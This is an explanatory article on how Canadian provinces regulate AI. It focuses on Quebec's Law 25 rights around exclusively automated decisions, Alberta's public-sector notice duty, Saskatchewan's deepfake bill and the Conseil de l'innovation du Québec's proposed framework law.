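# Provincial AI governance in Canada: Quebec and Ontario

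## What provinces may regulate and the legal tools they use

Canada's ten provinces use statutes, regulations and administrative instructions to control how businesses and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI). Canada has no general federal statute on AI, so much of the law that binds an organisation comes from its province, and the provinces regulate different things. Quebec's 2021 privacy reform, known as Law 25, gives people rights when an organisation makes a decision about them exclusively by automated processing of their personal information. Ontario has a statute on AI in its public sector, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024 (EDSTA). Alberta requires its public bodies to give notice when they use certain automated systems, and in November 2026 the government of Saskatchewan introduced a bill against deceptive AI content. No province has a general AI law, although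 an advisory body to the Quebec government called for one in 2024.

### Who may legislate on AI

The Constitution Act, 1867 lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament and the provincial legislatures may each make laws. AI is on neither list, so when someone challenges a statute on AI, a court must decide what the statute mainly does and which listed subject that belongs to. A rule on software that screens job applicants is in substance employment law, and a rule on fake recordings of political candidates is election law.

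The provinces' widest power is over property and civil rights in the province, which includes contracts, civil liability, consumer protection, most employment and the conduct of most businesses. Provinces also legislate on local or private matters, and they control their own ministries, hospitals, schools and municipalities. They may enforce a valid provincial law with fines or even imprisonment, but criminal law belongs to Parliament, as do banking, telecommunications and transport between provinces. Parliament also has power over trade and commerce, but the courts have long limited it to trade that crosses a provincial or national border and to general regulation of trade across the country, so it does not cover every AI product.

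In practice the powers overlap. The province can regulate a Quebec insurer that sets premiums with a machine-learning model. A bank that scores loan applicants with such a model is federally regulated, but in *Bank of Montreal v. Marcotte* (2014) the Supreme Court of Canada applied parts of Quebec's consumer protection statute to banks' credit cards. If valid provincial and federal laws conflict, the federal law prevails.

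Benoît Pelletier, a constitutional scholar and former Quebec minister, argued that Quebec can and should regulate AI. *Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024), a report for the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec (the Conseil), the advisory body that proposed a Quebec AI law, cites his argument in a footnote. It is easier to defend the claim that Quebec can regulate AI than the claim that it should, because most of what people worry about when an organisation uses AI on them (a refused lease, a biased hiring tool, a misused medical file) already falls under property and civil rights or under the province's control of its own services. This power is territorial, so Quebec can set conditions for the use of a model in Quebec but has no general authority over how a company in California trains one.

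The Conseil's reasons for regulating AI are practical. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy write that existing legal norms are hard to apply to AI and leave gaps, and that years of laissez-faire have had harmful effects, including disinformation, discrimination and surveillance. They add that businesses need to know the rules to make sound decisions about AI.

Critics of provincial regulation can object that a company selling one hiring tool across Canada may have to meet several definitions of AI, give several forms of notice and answer to several regulators, and that the cost weighs most on small firms. How serious this problem is depends on what the province regulates. Provincial rules on design would fragment the market badly, because it is impractical for a developer to build a separate version of a model for each province. Rules on use are cheaper to vary. For example, an employer can give Quebec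 applicants a notice that it does not give elsewhere.

Fragmentation is also a weaker argument in constitutional law than in policy. In the *Reference re Securities Act* (2011), the federal government defended a single national securities regulator partly on the ground that capital markets had become national. The Supreme Court rejected the proposed statute because it regulated the day-to-day securities business, which the provinces could do themselves, but the court left Parliament room to address risks to the country as a whole. A federal statute covering every business use of AI would be open to the same challenge, while one limited to risks that no province could manage alone would be easier to defend.

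### The federal position in late 2026

The federal government tried to set common rules through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which it introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It based AIDA on the federal trade power, and the act's duties would have applied to AI activities in the course of international or interprovincial trade. The heaviest duties would have applied to "high-impact" systems, a class that later regulations would define. Bill C-27 was still before a House of Commons committee when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, so it lapsed.

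Federal policy has since moved to narrower measures. On 4 June 2026, the government released a national strategy, *AI for All*. *Canada's AI for All Strategy* (Promislow, Burns and colleagues, 2026) describes its six pillars, the first of which concerns protecting Canadians and democratic institutions. The strategy's commitments include measures on watermarking AI-generated content, a Canada Trusted AI Certification program and $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The strategy indicates what the government intends to fund and legislate, but it does not bind businesses.

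That legislation includes Bill C-36, which the government introduced in June 2026. It would enact a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act and amend the current federal privacy law for businesses. Promislow and colleagues link it to the strategy's aims of recognising a fundamental right to privacy and protecting children's information. Bill C-34, on online safety, was introduced the same month and deals with AI more directly. It would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies, with protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work needed* (2026). The radio station CKOM reported that the bill sets an outright age limit for social media but not for chatbots. Both bills were still proposals in the summer of 2026 and would impose no duties until Parliament passed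 them and their provisions came into force.

The government also consulted the public on AI transparency until 23 September 2026. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ottawa launches public consultations on AI transparency* (2026), the questions covered:

- identification of AI-generated content
- disclosure that a person is dealing with an AI system
- published information on how systems work and how developers built them
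- reports of serious incidents
- the tracking of AI agents, meaning systems that take actions on a user's behalf

The government's discussion paper proposes holding both organisations that develop AI and those that deploy it responsible. If Parliament legislated along those lines, the federal rules would cover much of what the provinces now regulate.

### When provincial privacy law replaces the federal one

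The federal and provincial governments have already had to settle who regulates whom in privacy law. The federal Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) applies by default to personal information that organisations anywhere in Canada collect, use or disclose in the course of commercial activity. But the federal cabinet may exempt organisations in a province whose own law it finds "substantially similar". It has granted exemptions based on the general private-sector privacy statutes of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia, and on several provinces' health information laws.

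The exemption covers only what happens to the information inside the province, and does not extend to federally regulated businesses such as banks, airlines and telephone companies. For example, a clothing chain that profiles its Montreal customers and keeps their data in Quebec follows Quebec's private-sector statute, as amended by Law 25, and answers to the province's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI). A Montreal bank branch follows PIPEDA. If a Calgary retailer sends customer files to an analytics firm in Toronto, Alberta's statute governs the collection in Calgary and PIPEDA governs the transfer out of the province.

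A Toronto retailer follows PIPEDA when it handles customers' information because Ontario has no general privacy statute for business. Neither PIPEDA nor an Ontario equivalent covers its employees, since PIPEDA protects employee information only in federally regulated businesses. An Ontario worker whose employer analyses staff emails with AI therefore has much less protection under privacy law than a worker in Quebec.

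Provincial public bodies stand outside this arrangement. A ministry, a school board or a public hospital follows its province's public-sector privacy law.

### What counts as an AI system

Privacy statutes apply to personal information regardless of the technology used, but a statute on AI needs to define AI. The usual starting point is the definition revised in November 2023 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body to which Canada belongs. The OECD counts a machine-based system as AI if it "infers" from its input how to produce a result, such as a forecast, a text, a suggestion or a decision, that can affect the physical world or a digital setting. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. The OECD adds that AI systems vary in their autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

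Under that definition, whether a system counts as AI depends mostly on whether it "infers". A model that learned from past loans to predict who will default is an AI system, and so is a chatbot that drafts letters, even if a person reads every letter before it goes out. A program that rejects every applicant with an income below $30,000 infers nothing on an ordinary reading, because it applies a threshold that a person chose. The boundary is less clear for expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that specialists wrote, because the OECD's explanatory memorandum counts some of them as AI.

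Which systems a law covers depends on the definition it uses. The income program probably falls outside a statute that uses the OECD's wording, but it can make an automated decision under Law 25, which requires only that the decision be based exclusively on automated processing of personal information. The letter-drafting chatbot is AI, but it doesn't make automated decisions under Law 25 because it doesn't make decisions about people.

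### Statutes, regulations, directives and guidelines

Governments put rules on AI into several kinds of document, which can look alike on the page and differ greatly in force.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament or a provincial legislature | Anyone its terms cover, private or public | Courts, regulators and penalties, as the statute provides |
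| Regulation | A cabinet, minister or agency, under a power in a statute | Those whom the statute allows it to cover | The means the statute provides; a court can strike down a regulation that exceeds the power |
| Directive | A government, for its own administration | Its ministries and agencies, not private firms | Internal oversight, audit and discipline |
| Guideline | A regulator | Nobody directly | Indirect: the regulator applies the underlying statute with the guideline in mind |

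The effect of a rule requiring organisations to tell people when a chatbot is answering them would depend on the legal tool used. If the rule were in a statute that covers business, it would bind a furniture store, and a regulator or court could penalise the store for ignoring it. A regulation could do the same, but only if a statute had given the government power to make rules on that subject. A cabinet directive would bind a provincial licensing office but not the store, and a citizen who met an undisclosed chatbot at that office could usually complain but not sue. A privacy regulator could include the rule in a guideline to explain how it interprets the store's duty of transparency, but the store could argue in court that the statute requires less.

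Rules in the table also differ in legal status. A rule is in force when people must obey it now, authorised when a statute lets the government make it but the government has not yet done so, and proposed when it exists in a bill, draft or report. The distinction matters for EDSTA, which leaves much of its content on AI to regulations, and for the Conseil's proposed framework law, which would set out principles and leave the detailed rules for later.

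### Saskatchewan's bill on deceptive content

A province can also legislate against one harm instead of regulating AI in general. Saskatchewan's government took this approach in 2026. Its throne speech on 27 October promised a law to prevent the misuse of AI, according to CKOM News' *Senior care, MAID and AI* (2026), and Justice Minister Tim McLeod tabled the bill on 17 November. The bill is not yet law.

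A Saskatchewan bill targets deepfakes, which are artificial recordings or images that pass for real ones. Simes (2026) reports in *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting use of fake AI content to deceive public* that the bill would require creators to clearly mark content as AI-generated if someone could reasonably believe it to be authentic. People deceived by an audio or visual deepfake could sue its creator. A court could set compensation, order the creator to destroy the content, and have it removed from platforms. The bill would also apply to AI-generated intimate images. Parody, satire and other uses would remain permitted as long as they are not manipulative.

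McLeod said that police would enforce the law, which suggests that it would create offences as well as allow lawsuits, but Simes reports no fine or prison term. Compensation and removal orders are ordinary matters of civil rights, so they fall well within provincial power, but a general ban on deception with criminal penalties would fall outside it.

The exception for satire is clear in extreme cases. A cartoonish video of the premier riding a combine harvester through the legislature needs no label, because nobody would believe it. The bill is meant for cases like a cloned voice that asks a grandmother for bail money. A deadpan satirical clip that many viewers take for news is a harder case. Its maker means no harm, but a reasonable person could believe it, which is the test for the marking duty. The federal Bill C-25, now law, bans imitations of political figures that people are likely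 to mistake for the real person, but only if the maker or distributor intends to mislead, and it has a defence for parody and satire, according to BetaKit's *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures*.

If its bill passes, Saskatchewan would at most be the first Canadian jurisdiction with a legislative framework for AI deception in general. McLeod called it the first with a framework on deceptive AI, but Alberta has already legislated on specific kinds. Alberta's rules on election deepfakes came into force on 16 April 2026, according to Elections Alberta's *Election Finances and Contributions Disclosure Act Summary of Changes* (2026). In its fall sitting, the province also passed a law on intimate images that includes digitally altered ones, according to the Government of Alberta's *Fall sitting concludes and delivers for Albertans* (2026). In the federal Parliament, the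 House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-277* proposes rules on online deepfakes in general, with monetary penalties.

Alberta's election rules also have a different enforcer. Elections Alberta's *The Problem with 'Deepfakes'* explains that election officials there can fine anyone who creates, distributes or publishes a prohibited deepfake. Under the Saskatchewan bill, a victim who wants compensation has to find the creator and go to court, which is a serious weakness against the fraud that the government cites most. Fraud is already a crime whether or not the caller uses AI, so Rod McKendrick of the Saskatchewan Seniors Mechanism, who appeared with McLeod, overstated the gap when he told reporters that authorities can do nothing about callers who impersonate grandchildren because there is no legislation. The usual difficulty is that the caller is anonymous and often abroad, and a right to sue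 does little to solve either problem.

The marking duty has a similar limit, because scammers will not label their fakes. It is more likely to affect advertisers, campaigners and hobbyists who can be identified and would rather comply. Bill C-34 would instead require social media platforms to label content, and platforms are far easier to find than individual creators. Canadian HR Reporter points out that this duty would not cover the AI companies whose systems generate the content. As Simes describes it, Saskatchewan's bill puts duties on creators and would not clearly cover those companies either.

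## Notice, explanation and review of automated decisions in Quebec and Alberta

Software can harm people when organisations use it to refuse them a job, a loan or a benefit. Since 22 September 2023, Quebec businesses and public bodies that make such a decision entirely by automated processing have had to tell the person, explain the decision on request and let the person put their case to a member of staff. Alberta's public bodies have had to give notice since June 2025. Their duty covers more systems than Quebec's but does not require explanation or review.

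### What the Quebec sections require

Section 12.1 of Quebec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (LégisQuébec, 1993) applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing of such information". The business must tell the person this by the time it informs them of the decision. If the person asks, it must also tell them what personal information it used, the reasons and the principal factors and parameters behind the decision, and that they have a right to have the information corrected. It must also let the person submit observations to an employee who is in a position to review the decision. Section 65.2 of the public-sector statute, which LégisQuébec publishes in French, puts the same duties on public bodies in almost the same words.

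Neither section gives anyone a right to refuse automation. A business may automate as many decisions as it likes if it gives notice and answers questions. The employee who receives the observations must be able to review the decision, but the sections set no deadline and do not require the employee to reply, give reasons or reverse the decision. The law firm Torys (2022) wrote that the reform gave consumers a right of "objection", which is accurate only if the word means a complaint that the business can reject.

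The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Under Article 22, an organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Lawyers long disagreed over whether Article 22 was a prohibition or only a right to object, a debate De Cooman examines in light of the *SCHUFA* case. In that 2023 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice treated it as a prohibition in principle. An employer in Paris therefore needs an exception before it rejects applicants by software alone, while an employer in Montreal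 only needs to tell them. However, Quebec's rule applies even if the decision is not significant.

### The test on three cases

The Quebec statutes do not define "decision" or "exclusively". The government has published a test for public bodies, Gouvernement du Québec's *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, with four questions:

- Does the organisation make a decision about a natural person?
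- Will the decision have effects on that person?
- Does it rest on personal information?
- Does it rest exclusively on automated processing, with no human intervention that has real repercussions?

If the answer to any question is "no", section 65.2 does not apply. The government issued the guide, not the CAI, and it does not bind courts, but section 12.1 uses the same key words, so businesses also have good reason to follow the guide. The question about effects, which has no counterpart in the statutes, sets a lower threshold than the GDPR's.

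Suppose an employer receives 2,000 résumés and a program discards 1,900 of them before a recruiter sees them. The guide lists rejecting a job application as an example of a decision with effects. The employer has made 1,900 automated decisions, because nobody looked at those files, however carefully the recruiter chooses among the remaining 100. The rule is not limited to AI, so a keyword search would also count, and Caron, in *Law 25*, gives a résumé filter as an example. The answer is less certain if the program only ranks the résumés and the recruiter stops reading at number 100. The employer could argue that the software sorted the files and rejected nobody, but the applicant ranked 1,400th lost the job because of the ranking, without anyone reading the file.

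In the loan case, a provincially regulated lender scores applicants with a model, and a clerk approves each result without opening the file. The clerk has no effect on the outcome, so this is an automated decision under the government's test. If the clerk checked pay slips, called applicants and sometimes departed from the score, the human involvement would be significant, and in Caron's account the rule would not apply. European law can also apply to the company that produces the score. In *SCHUFA*, the court held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Section 12.1 binds the business that makes the decision, so it is doubtful that a Quebec credit bureau would owe the borrower an explanation under it.

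The hardest case is an AI agent that reads a claimant's file, checks eligibility and drafts a refusal of benefits for an official to sign. An official who signs the draft without reading it is in the same position as the clerk. An official who reads the draft but not the file can catch a bad argument but miss a document that the agent overlooked. The more plausible test for "real repercussions" is whether the official had the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. An investigator could check how long officials spend on each file and how often they depart from the draft. Requiring the official to have changed the result would make little sense, because every refusal that a careful official agreed with would then count as automated.

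Whether a decision uses personal information is rarely in dispute in such cases. The private-sector act defines it as any information about a natural person that makes it possible to identify them, directly or indirectly. Résumés with the names removed still meet this definition if the employer can link each score to an applicant, which it must do to send rejections. The act does exempt a person's name, title and work contact details from these rules, so a program that ranks sales prospects by job title falls outside section 12.1. A predicted trait, such as the likelihood that an applicant will quit within a year, probably counts as personal information. The CAI's five-year report, *Transparence et vie privée* (2026), recommends that the statutes expressly include inferences from profiling in the definition.

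### The résumé case from purchase to complaint

A business that plans to buy, build or overhaul a system that handles personal information, such as the employer's filter, must carry out a privacy impact assessment and involve its privacy officer from the start. The assessment must be proportionate to the sensitivity, quantity and purpose of the information. The act does not require a test for bias, but the government's guide recommends that public bodies use an algorithmic impact analysis to test for it. The CAI has proposed making such an analysis compulsory for AI systems intended to make automated decisions about people.

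When applicants send in their résumés, the employer must tell them why it is collecting the information and by what means. Under the CAI's recruitment guidance, employers must also inform candidates about the use of AI in hiring, according to DLA Piper's *Quebec's privacy regulator puts spotlight on employee hiring practices*. The act defines profiling as the collection and use of personal information to assess a person's characteristics, such as work performance, health or behaviour. A filter that predicts who will perform well fits this definition, but one that checks for a nursing licence hardly does. An employer that uses technology with profiling functions must tell applicants beforehand and explain how to activate those functions, which implies that they are off by default. This duty comes closer to a right to refuse than anything in section 12.1, and it also applies when a human makes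 the final decision.

Suppose the filter rejects a nurse because it treats two years of parental leave as a lack of recent experience. The rejection email must disclose that the decision was automated. But many employers never answer unsuccessful applicants, and section 12.1 requires notice only by the time the business informs the person of the decision. An employer that never replies could argue that notice was never due. The wording allows this reading, though it would reward employers for ignoring applicants, and the CAI or a court could well reject it. Ontario's job-advertisement rule avoids the problem by requiring disclosure before anyone applies.

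If the nurse learns of the automation and asks for an explanation, the employer must give her the employment dates that the filter used and the factors that led to the rejection, such as a minimum of three years' recent work. It does not have to disclose source code. The employer can easily give reasons when the filter applies fixed rules. If a large language model ranked the résumés, the employer could prompt the model to explain her low ranking, but the explanation might sound reasonable without reflecting what produced the ranking.

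Her right to correction helps if the program misread her dates, but not if the dates are right and the rule is unfair. In that case she can explain the leave to a recruiter who has the authority to reopen her application. An assistant who only forwards complaints would not satisfy the section. The recruiter may reinstate her application or refuse, and by then the job may be gone. Quebec's human rights charter may give her a stronger claim, because a rule that penalises parental leave can amount to discrimination.

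The employer must keep the information it used for at least a year after the decision. The nurse can also complain to the CAI, anonymously if she wishes. The CAI can inspect the employer's premises, demand documents from anyone and order corrective measures.

### Penalties and damages

The private-sector act provides for three financial consequences, which differ in what triggers them.

| Consequence | Who decides | Grounds | Amount |
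|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative penalty | A person whom the CAI designates | Failure to inform the person or to allow observations under section 12.1 | Up to $10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater; up to $50,000 for an individual |
| Penal fine | A court | Disobeying a CAI order, among other offences | $15,000 to $25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater; $5,000 to $100,000 for an individual |
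| Punitive damages | A court | An infringement that causes injury and is intentional or a gross fault | At least $1,000 |

The list of offences does not include a breach of section 12.1, although a prosecutor could argue that an undisclosed automated decision is an unlawful use of personal information. The CAI must send a notice of non-compliance before it imposes an administrative penalty, and a business can avoid the penalty by giving an undertaking to fix the problem and honouring that undertaking. The $1,000 minimum matters most in a class action. An employer that deliberately hid its automated filter from 5,000 applicants could owe at least $5 million, but only if each of them suffered an injury, and many would not have been hired anyway.

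Public bodies face lighter penalties than businesses do. BLG's *Réforme des lois québécoises en matière de protection des renseignements personnels* explains that the CAI cannot impose administrative penalties on them. The heaviest penal fine in their statute is $150,000 for a first offence. A claimant who was refused benefits with the help of an AI agent can often get more from ordinary administrative law, because many benefit statutes allow an internal review and then an appeal to the Tribunal administratif du Québec, which can change the decision.

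The act requires privacy impact assessments but sets no specific penalty for skipping them. The CAI has asked the legislature to add one.

### What the CAI has decided so far

Enforcement has been light. On 9 January 2026, in answer to a request about data breaches, the CAI (2026) stated that it had imposed no administrative penalties. There also appears to be no published CAI order based on section 12.1 or 65.2. Limited resources are part of the reason. The CAI's annual budget rose from $8.3 million in 2021–2022 to $12.2 million in 2026–2027, and its authorised staff rose from 73 to 92 positions, but it considers these increases too small for its added duties. Enforcement also depends on complaints from the people the rule protects, and an applicant who never receives a notice has no particular reason to complain.

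The CAI's decisions on automated tools are based on older and more general duties. *Bridging the Gap*, a presentation on AI oversight, dates the Val-des-Cerfs decision to 9 November 2022, ten months before the new sections came into force. In that case, a school service centre east of Montreal had used student data to build a tool that predicted which sixth-grade pupils were at risk of dropping out. The CAI treated the predictions as new personal information and held that generating them counted as collection, so the centre needed a valid purpose and had to inform families. The CAI accepted the purpose but found that the centre had not informed families properly. It required corrections but did not ban the tool.

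Gratton pointed out in *The CAI rules on the interpretation of new AI requirements* that the decision referred to provisions of Law 25 that were not yet in force and gave an early view of how the CAI might apply them. Yet section 65.2 would probably not cover the same tool today, because it applies to decisions made without human involvement, and here a teacher acts on the prediction by offering a child extra help. The duties that the CAI enforced at Val-des-Cerfs apply to any use of personal information, so they are more useful against predictive tools than section 65.2. In its 2026 report, the CAI asked the legislature to state in the statutes that creating or inferring personal information counts as collecting it.

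In a later case, a business planned to use a biometric system on visitors to its establishments. According to Gowling WLG's *CAI strengthens its oversight of biometrics and SINs*, the CAI found the collection necessary but ordered the business to report on false positives and bias in its algorithms every six months for two years. The finding of necessity depends on an earlier phase of the case, which was still before the Court of Québec. The order gives the regulator regular information about errors, whereas under section 12.1 it would learn of them one complaint at a time.

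### Whether a token reviewer defeats the rule

Critics of the word "exclusively" object that an organisation can escape the rule by adding a person who approves whatever the software proposes. The government's test addresses this in principle, since a reviewer without real influence does not count, but the organisation itself judges whether its reviewer has influence. If it decides so, it sends no notice, and the person affected never learns that there was anything to dispute. The problem is larger in public services, where much AI is meant to assist officials. Obvia's *Encadrer l'usage de l'IA dans les services publics* (2026), a brief to Quebec's ombudsman, lists the analysis of applications and support for decisions among the intended uses of AI.

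Some bodies favour rules that also cover partly automated decisions. According to the law firm Lavery, a Quebec advisory committee on labour, the CCTM, wants the CAI to encourage employers to tell employees about both partly and fully automated decisions. The federal government's directive on automated decision-making, which binds its departments, covers administrative decisions that rest "completely or in part" on automated processing, according to the Secrétariat du Conseil du Trésor du Canada's French-language *Guide sur la portée de la Directive sur la prise de décisions* (2024).

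Businesses reply that a wider trigger would burden trivial uses. Torys counts algorithms that recommend content or search results among automated decision processes, and nobody needs an explanation and a human review of each film a streaming service suggests. If partial automation were enough to trigger the rule, it could also apply to an employee who sorts a customer list in a spreadsheet. Industry groups looked for a limit even under the existing wording, and their guide, IAB Canada's *Notification des traitements automatisés/intelligence artificielle* (2022), considered it reasonable to focus on certain decisions.

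The objection is sound against a wider trigger with no threshold, but a threshold can meet it. The law could require notice whenever software contributes substantially to a decision about someone's job, credit, housing or benefits, and exempt film suggestions. The federal directive already scales its requirements to the impact of the decision. Notice would then depend first on what is at stake for the person, and only then on how attentive the reviewer was, which is harder to prove. The CAI's report partly supports both sides of the argument. The CAI finds that procedural safeguards sometimes burden low-risk practices heavily, while risky ones continue as long as the organisation follows the procedure. It also doubts that individual control protects people well enough against much more powerful organisations, and a better notice would not correct that imbalance.

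### Alberta's wider but thinner duty

Alberta's Protection of Privacy Act, in force since 11 June 2025, omits the word "exclusively" from its notice requirement. Section 5(2)(d), as quoted in Mondaq's *Alberta's new privacy laws are now in effect*, requires a public body to disclose its intention to use personal information in an automated system to "generate content or make decisions, recommendations or predictions". The Government of Alberta's summary, *Protection of Privacy Act for Albertans*, confirms that the duty extends to recommendations and predictions. A public body therefore cannot avoid the duty by adding a token reviewer. If an Alberta ministry used the benefits agent, it would have to notify claimants even if an official studied every file, because the agent generates a draft and recommends a result. A school board using a dropout predictor like the one at Val-des-Cerfs would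 also have to give notice.

Alberta's public bodies must also give notice earlier, when they collect the information, according to Mondaq's *Alberta proposes modernized public sector privacy and information access legislation*. In Quebec, notice may come with the refusal. A claimant who knows at the start that software will assess the file can fill in the form more carefully. But Alberta's section 5(2)(d) gives the claimant no right to reasons for a particular result or to a review by someone who can change it, so the claimant must rely on other law for both. The act binds only public bodies, not private lenders or employers.

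The breadth of Alberta's notice duty again raises the problem of trivial uses. Mondaq's analysis of the bill found no definition of "automated system" or "generate content", and on a literal reading a program that fills names into form letters might qualify. Public bodies could satisfy the duty by putting one standard sentence on every form, which would inform almost nobody. Alberta's Information and Privacy Commissioner welcomed the duty but warned in OIPC's *Letter to Minister Glubish regarding Bill 33 the Protection of Privacy Act* (November 2024) that the act or a regulation must specify the content and method of the notice. The duty also depends on what a public body intends when it collects the information, so a ministry that later buys an AI system and runs it on old files may not have to give notice.

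## The proposed Quebec framework law and the rules adopted instead

Law 25 applies to AI only when it handles personal information. It does not help a tenant who gets wrong advice about eviction from a business's chatbot without typing in any personal details. In 2024 the Conseil proposed a statute that would cover AI whether or not it handles personal information, but Quebec has not adopted it and has relied on narrower rules instead. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (MCN), which sets AI rules for public bodies, requires them to declare their AI projects. The Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), Quebec's financial regulator, has drafted a guideline for the institutions it supervises. Neither measure covers an ordinary employer, shop or landlord.

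### How the Conseil made its report

The government asked the Conseil in April 2023 to study how Quebec should regulate AI. The Conseil brought together nearly 250 experts on six themes, received more than 420 answers to a public questionnaire and held a forum for nearly 1,500 people. It published *Prêt pour l'IA* on 5 February 2024. In it, Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy make 12 priority recommendations and 25 complementary ones. Only the first two priority recommendations concern the framework law and its regulator. The others deal with labour law, schools, research funding, computing power, data and AI projects in government. The last priority recommendation calls for a transitional steering committee within three months.

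The experts on governance met over a tight summer schedule and did not try to work out a bill in detail, according to their group's report, the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Le cadre de gouvernance de l'intelligence artificielle*. They considered the European Union's graduated approach to risk the most promising model. They also warned against haste, although many participants in the November 2023 forum wanted the government to act without delay.

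### What the law would contain

The Conseil's first recommendation is to start work without delay on a framework law dedicated to the development and deployment of AI in society. (One page of the report prints the labour-law recommendation under this number by mistake.)

The law's guiding principles would draw on the Montreal Declaration, a set of ten principles for responsible AI that experts and citizens wrote in 2017 and 2018. The declaration's principles include well-being, privacy, equity and prudence. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy acknowledge that government and business see the declaration as hard to put into practice, so they want the law to turn principles into duties. Their main example is transparency, which could become a right, absent from Law 25, to know that one is dealing with an AI system when a public body or a business provides a service.

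The proposed law would bind public bodies, businesses and individuals, whether they develop, distribute or use AI. The lapsed federal bill, AIDA, would have left out public bodies and private individuals. The Quebec law's requirements would depend on the risk of each use, and Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggest four levels.

| Risk | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Surveillance of a population; manipulation of children or vulnerable people; scoring citizens on their behaviour | Ban |
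| High | Biometric identification in regulated sectors such as aviation or health; management of infrastructure | Binding rules |
| Limited | A chatbot that serves customers online | Minimum standards of transparency |
| Minimal or none | A restaurant booking tool; software that sorts products from an assembly line | No particular control |

Foundation models are an exception to this scheme because they have no single use to classify. Developers train them on very large datasets, and others adapt them to many tasks. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy write that prudence could call for specific rules on such models to avoid a loss of control, but they propose none. The exception is large because most current chatbots and AI agents run on foundation models. A Montreal firm that builds a booking assistant on an American model would need to know whether it is responsible only for the assistant or also for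 faults in the model.

### A chatbot and a facial recognition system

A town that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about garbage collection would only have to tell residents that they are dealing with software, because the risk is limited. If the town let the chatbot decide who gets subsidised housing, a family could lose its home because of a mistake. Binding rules would probably apply in that case, because the Conseil wants the law to protect people from systems that carry a high risk to human rights, although housing is not among the high-risk examples. A toy company that used the same chatbot to pressure children into buying would fall under the ban on manipulation.

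A restaurant's booking chatbot is hard to classify because booking tools appear at the lowest level and chatbots one level up. The choice of level would matter little if the right to know covered every service that a business provides, because the restaurant would have to disclose the chatbot either way.

The risk level of facial recognition also depends on how it is used. A hospital that identifies patients by their faces at admission would face binding rules. The law would ban a city from using the same software to follow everyone who crosses a public square, because that would be surveillance of a population. A gym that admits members by face is harder to classify, because the high-risk example is limited to regulated sectors. Quebec's statute on information technology already requires the gym to get each member's express consent to verify identity by biometrics. The gym must also tell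 the CAI beforehand and disclose any biometric database at least 60 days before it goes into service.

Some of the Conseil's classifications are open to dispute. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy count preliminary screening for skin cancer among the less risky uses of AI in health care. A false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, but a missed melanoma can kill, so a regulator could reasonably treat the tool as high-risk. They concede that classifying risks will be difficult and that the scheme's success depends on it.

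### The independent authority

The Conseil's second recommendation is that an authority independent of the executive enforce the law and have the power to recommend and draft regulations under it. The government could create a new body or choose an existing one. The authority would inspect organisations, handle complaints, certify systems and impose administrative penalties. It could also run a regulatory "sandbox", in which a firm tests a product under supervision for a limited time, exempt from certain rules. Canadian securities regulators already do this for financial technology.

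The authority would not replace existing regulators. If a company's AI system violated people's privacy, for example, the authority could investigate with the CAI and the federal privacy commissioner. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy suggest it might even direct other regulators' work on AI. That could conflict with the independence of the CAI, whose members the National Assembly appoints.

### Gaps in the law and overlap with Ottawa

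The case for the law starts with the claim that existing law has gaps. An applicant who suspects that a hiring model discriminates has to prove it, even though the model is opaque and the employer holds the data. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy point out that the law does not clearly define how victims of algorithmic bias can prove it or obtain redress. This is the most convincing gap they describe, and Quebec can close it because it controls the rules of evidence in civil claims and under its own human rights charter.

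Quebec cannot close other gaps on their list because copyright and competition are federal subjects. They mention that developers train generative AI on works without permission and that opaque systems complicate competition law. The gaps Quebec can close do not always require a framework law. The legislature could provide, for instance, that once an applicant shows unequal results, the employer must prove that its hiring tool does not discriminate. That amendment would help the applicant sooner than a statute that depends on later regulations.

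Critics can also object that a Quebec law would duplicate federal rules. AIDA was still before Parliament when the Conseil reported, and the Conseil answered that Quebec should stay compatible with federal and international norms but could go further. The objection became much weaker when AIDA lapsed. It is somewhat stronger again because the federal reforms covered in Droit-inc's *Réformes majeures aux lois fédérales régissant la protection de la vie privée* (2026) concern both privacy and AI chatbots. Duplication is hardly a concern for Quebec's own ministries, schools and hospitals.

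### Clear rules and their cost to small firms

Businesses are supposed to benefit too, because they can plan better when they know the rules. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy borrow an example from the business scholar Michael Porter to show that regulation can stimulate innovation. Dutch limits on agricultural chemicals led flower growers to develop closed greenhouse systems, in which plants grow in water and rock wool instead of soil. This reduced the risk of infestation and therefore the need for pesticides.

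The analogy is imperfect because the Dutch growers faced definite limits on what they could use. A framework law would at first give firms only principles and an authority, and they would not learn their specific duties until the regulations came out. Until then, a company developing a hiring tool might know less about its future costs than it does today.

Small firms would feel those costs most. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy acknowledge that many already struggle to comply with new privacy requirements because they lack money and expertise. The two propose adjusting penalties to the size of the business and offering small firms support, but lower penalties do not make a risk assessment cheaper. The risk levels would help more, since a bakery that uses AI to plan shifts would probably have few or no obligations. A ten-person company that sells hiring software would still face the full requirements,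 which is defensible because a biased filter harms applicants equally, whatever the size of the company that made it.

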